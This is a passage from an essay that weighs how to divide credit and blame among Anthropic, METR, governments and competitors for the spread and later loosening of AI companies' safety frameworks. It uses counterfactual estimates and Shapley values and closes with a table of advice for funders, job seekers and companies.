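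Defenders of Shapley values can avoid this mistake by treating the regulator's decision as a fixed fact rather than as another contributor. In the discussion of his article, Manheim accepts that Shapley values are for decisions that are still open. He adds that a large organisation can seldom treat others' decisions as fixed, because others will adjust their plans to its behaviour next time. This is a fair point about leading AI companies, which watch one another closely, but a company can include those reactions in an ordinary counterfactual estimate. The counterfactual therefore seems the better guide to whether to act, while Shapley values are more useful for dividing praise or prize money afterwards.

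### The case for leading by example

People who value leading by example think Anthropic's decision to go first changed what other companies considered normal. A conventional estimate could miss this effect. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) discusses interventions whose benefits arrive all at once instead of growing steadily. Two farmers have to move a rock that neither can lift alone. The first to arrive cannot move it, so the second seems to achieve everything, although both were needed. Social norms can change in the same way. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority had given it up.

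If other AI companies would adopt a practice only after three competitors had, the first adopter would seem to have had no effect until the third one acted. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value could handle such cases in principle but requires far more information than anyone has in aid and development. Researchers studying AI companies have even less, since they don't know whether there was a threshold or how many companies it took to reach it.

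An early adopter's policy can also do good even if nobody copies it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's models would not have become as hard to trick into helping with dangerous weapons without something very much like its policy. This benefit doesn't depend on whether OpenAI or anyone else followed, so it counts towards an assessment of the policy but not towards Anthropic's credit for influencing others.

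### The case for crediting advisers and governments

Those who give more credit to advisers think METR could have found another developer to go first. On this view, Anthropic deserves credit only for the months before METR would have found one, though those months could still be valuable.

Those who give more credit to governments think officials would have demanded something like a framework anyway. Anthropic could still claim part of the credit for a law based on company practice, but only for the difference between that law and the one legislators would otherwise have passed. On Karnofsky's assessment, that difference is limited. He thinks having a policy like Anthropic's is a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that governments have not come close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards or a pause.

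### The critics' case

Some critics in the AI safety community accept that Anthropic may have influenced its competitors' policies but think it did more harm by speeding up AI development. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and published research showing that larger models trained on more data performed predictably better. The critics argue that this work encouraged other companies to build larger models, and that founding Anthropic added another strong competitor. Some also object to Anthropic's own policy, because it implied that a company could keep building more powerful models responsibly and may have made stricter laws seem less urgent.

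The company-months example gives a rough idea of what the critics have to show. Suppose Anthropic's existence led five competitors to build more dangerous models one month sooner, for a total of 5 company-months of harm. This harm would outweigh the 42.5 company-months of benefit if a month of faster progress did more than 8.5 times as much damage as a month of the framework did good. That is quite possible if the frameworks changed little and the models are as dangerous as Anthropic says they may become, but much less likely if the frameworks prevented serious accidents.

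Anthropic's defenders reply that other companies would have built these models anyway. The critics answer that Google, which invented the architecture behind the GPT models, fully committed to such products only after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing it to the public.

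Both sides should apply the same test to benefits and harms. Anyone who says that powerful models were coming anyway should also ask whether safety frameworks were. Critics who think Anthropic's models influenced competitors should explain why its safety policy did not. The reason may be that companies have more incentive to copy a profitable product than an expensive safeguard. It also matters whether credit and blame belong to the company or its founders. GPT-2 and GPT-3 count against the founders but not against Anthropic, which did not yet exist when OpenAI built them.

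### Blame for weaker rules that others copy

The same formula can measure how much Anthropic is to blame if other companies copied its retreat. If three competitors each dropped a safety commitment six months sooner because Anthropic dropped it, the loss would be 18 company-months of protection.

The value of a commitment can change over time, so it would be a mistake simply to subtract the 18 months lost from the 42.5 months gained. A promise to pause probably matters more when a company's models are close to being able to cause a catastrophe. If each lost month were worth three times as much as each month gained earlier, the loss would equal 54 of the earlier months, which is more than the 42.5 gained.

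Karnofsky defends version 3.0 partly by arguing that the lost commitments were worth little. He argues that a company that had promised to pause only to look good would abandon the promise as soon as keeping it hurt the company. He also thinks that changing the policy at the last moment could have sent a much worse "race-to-the-bottom" signal than a planned revision. If he is right about what the promises were worth, Anthropic deserves little blame for their disappearance, but also little credit for having spread them except where they made companies work harder on safeguards in the meantime.

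Overdetermination can hide blame as well as credit. OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025, and Anthropic loosened its own in February 2026. If either example alone would have led a third company to do the same, neither made a counterfactual difference to that company. Sempere considers ten people who each copy and release OpenAI's GPT-2 model, when any one release is enough to do all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have caused the same harm. The Shapley value gives each of them a tenth of the blame.

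*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) also uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. However, it notes that the law may sometimes assign full blame to everyone who is sufficiently responsible instead of dividing it. Under that approach, OpenAI could not reduce its blame by pointing to Anthropic.

In 1984, Parfit argued that an act could be wrong because it belonged to a set of acts that together caused harm, even if that act alone made no difference. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. A company that weakens its rules after several competitors have done so could use the later view in its defence, but only if its retreat had no further effect. That is hard to be sure of, since the next company may count how many have already retreated.

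### Funding, careers and company strategy

These views lead to different advice.

| View | Funders | People choosing a job | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example matters most | Support first trials of new safeguards and publish the results | Develop safeguards at a leading company that others could copy | Go first, and tell competitors what it cost |
| Advisers matter most | Support organisations that advise several companies | Work for an evaluator or adviser | Let advisers share what they learned with competitors |
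| Governments matter most | Support policy research and enforcement | Work for a regulator or legislature | Back binding rules for the whole industry |
| Speeding up AI does more harm than the example does good | Do not fund leading developers | Avoid jobs that make models more capable | Slow down, or stop building more powerful models |

How much credit Anthropic deserves for 2023 doesn't directly tell us what further work or funding would achieve now. Šimčikas similarly warns that his estimate of past campaigns doesn't show what an additional donation would achieve. Anthropic may have had a large effect by publishing the first framework, but now that twelve companies have one, helping a thirteenth publish would be a different project with a different value. METR may deserve most of the credit for the original idea and still have little use for more money if it cannot find enough qualified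 staff.

How much difference someone makes by taking a job depends on what would happen if the employer hired the next-best candidate instead. Even if Anthropic changed the whole industry, a person might make little difference by joining it if many equally good people have applied. A less famous evaluator that has struggled to fill a post could be a better choice. The critics would add that even a safety researcher may help a developer sell its products.

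A company that wants to influence its competitors should look for practices that work, that competitors can afford, and that competitors wouldn't soon adopt anyway. Adopting a safeguard three months before the law requires it adds little. Publishing a new safeguard's costs and failures could speed up adoption more than announcing another broad policy would. A company that plans to loosen a rule should also consider its influence. If its reason applies only to its own models, saying so clearly would make it harder for competitors to use the change as an excuse.
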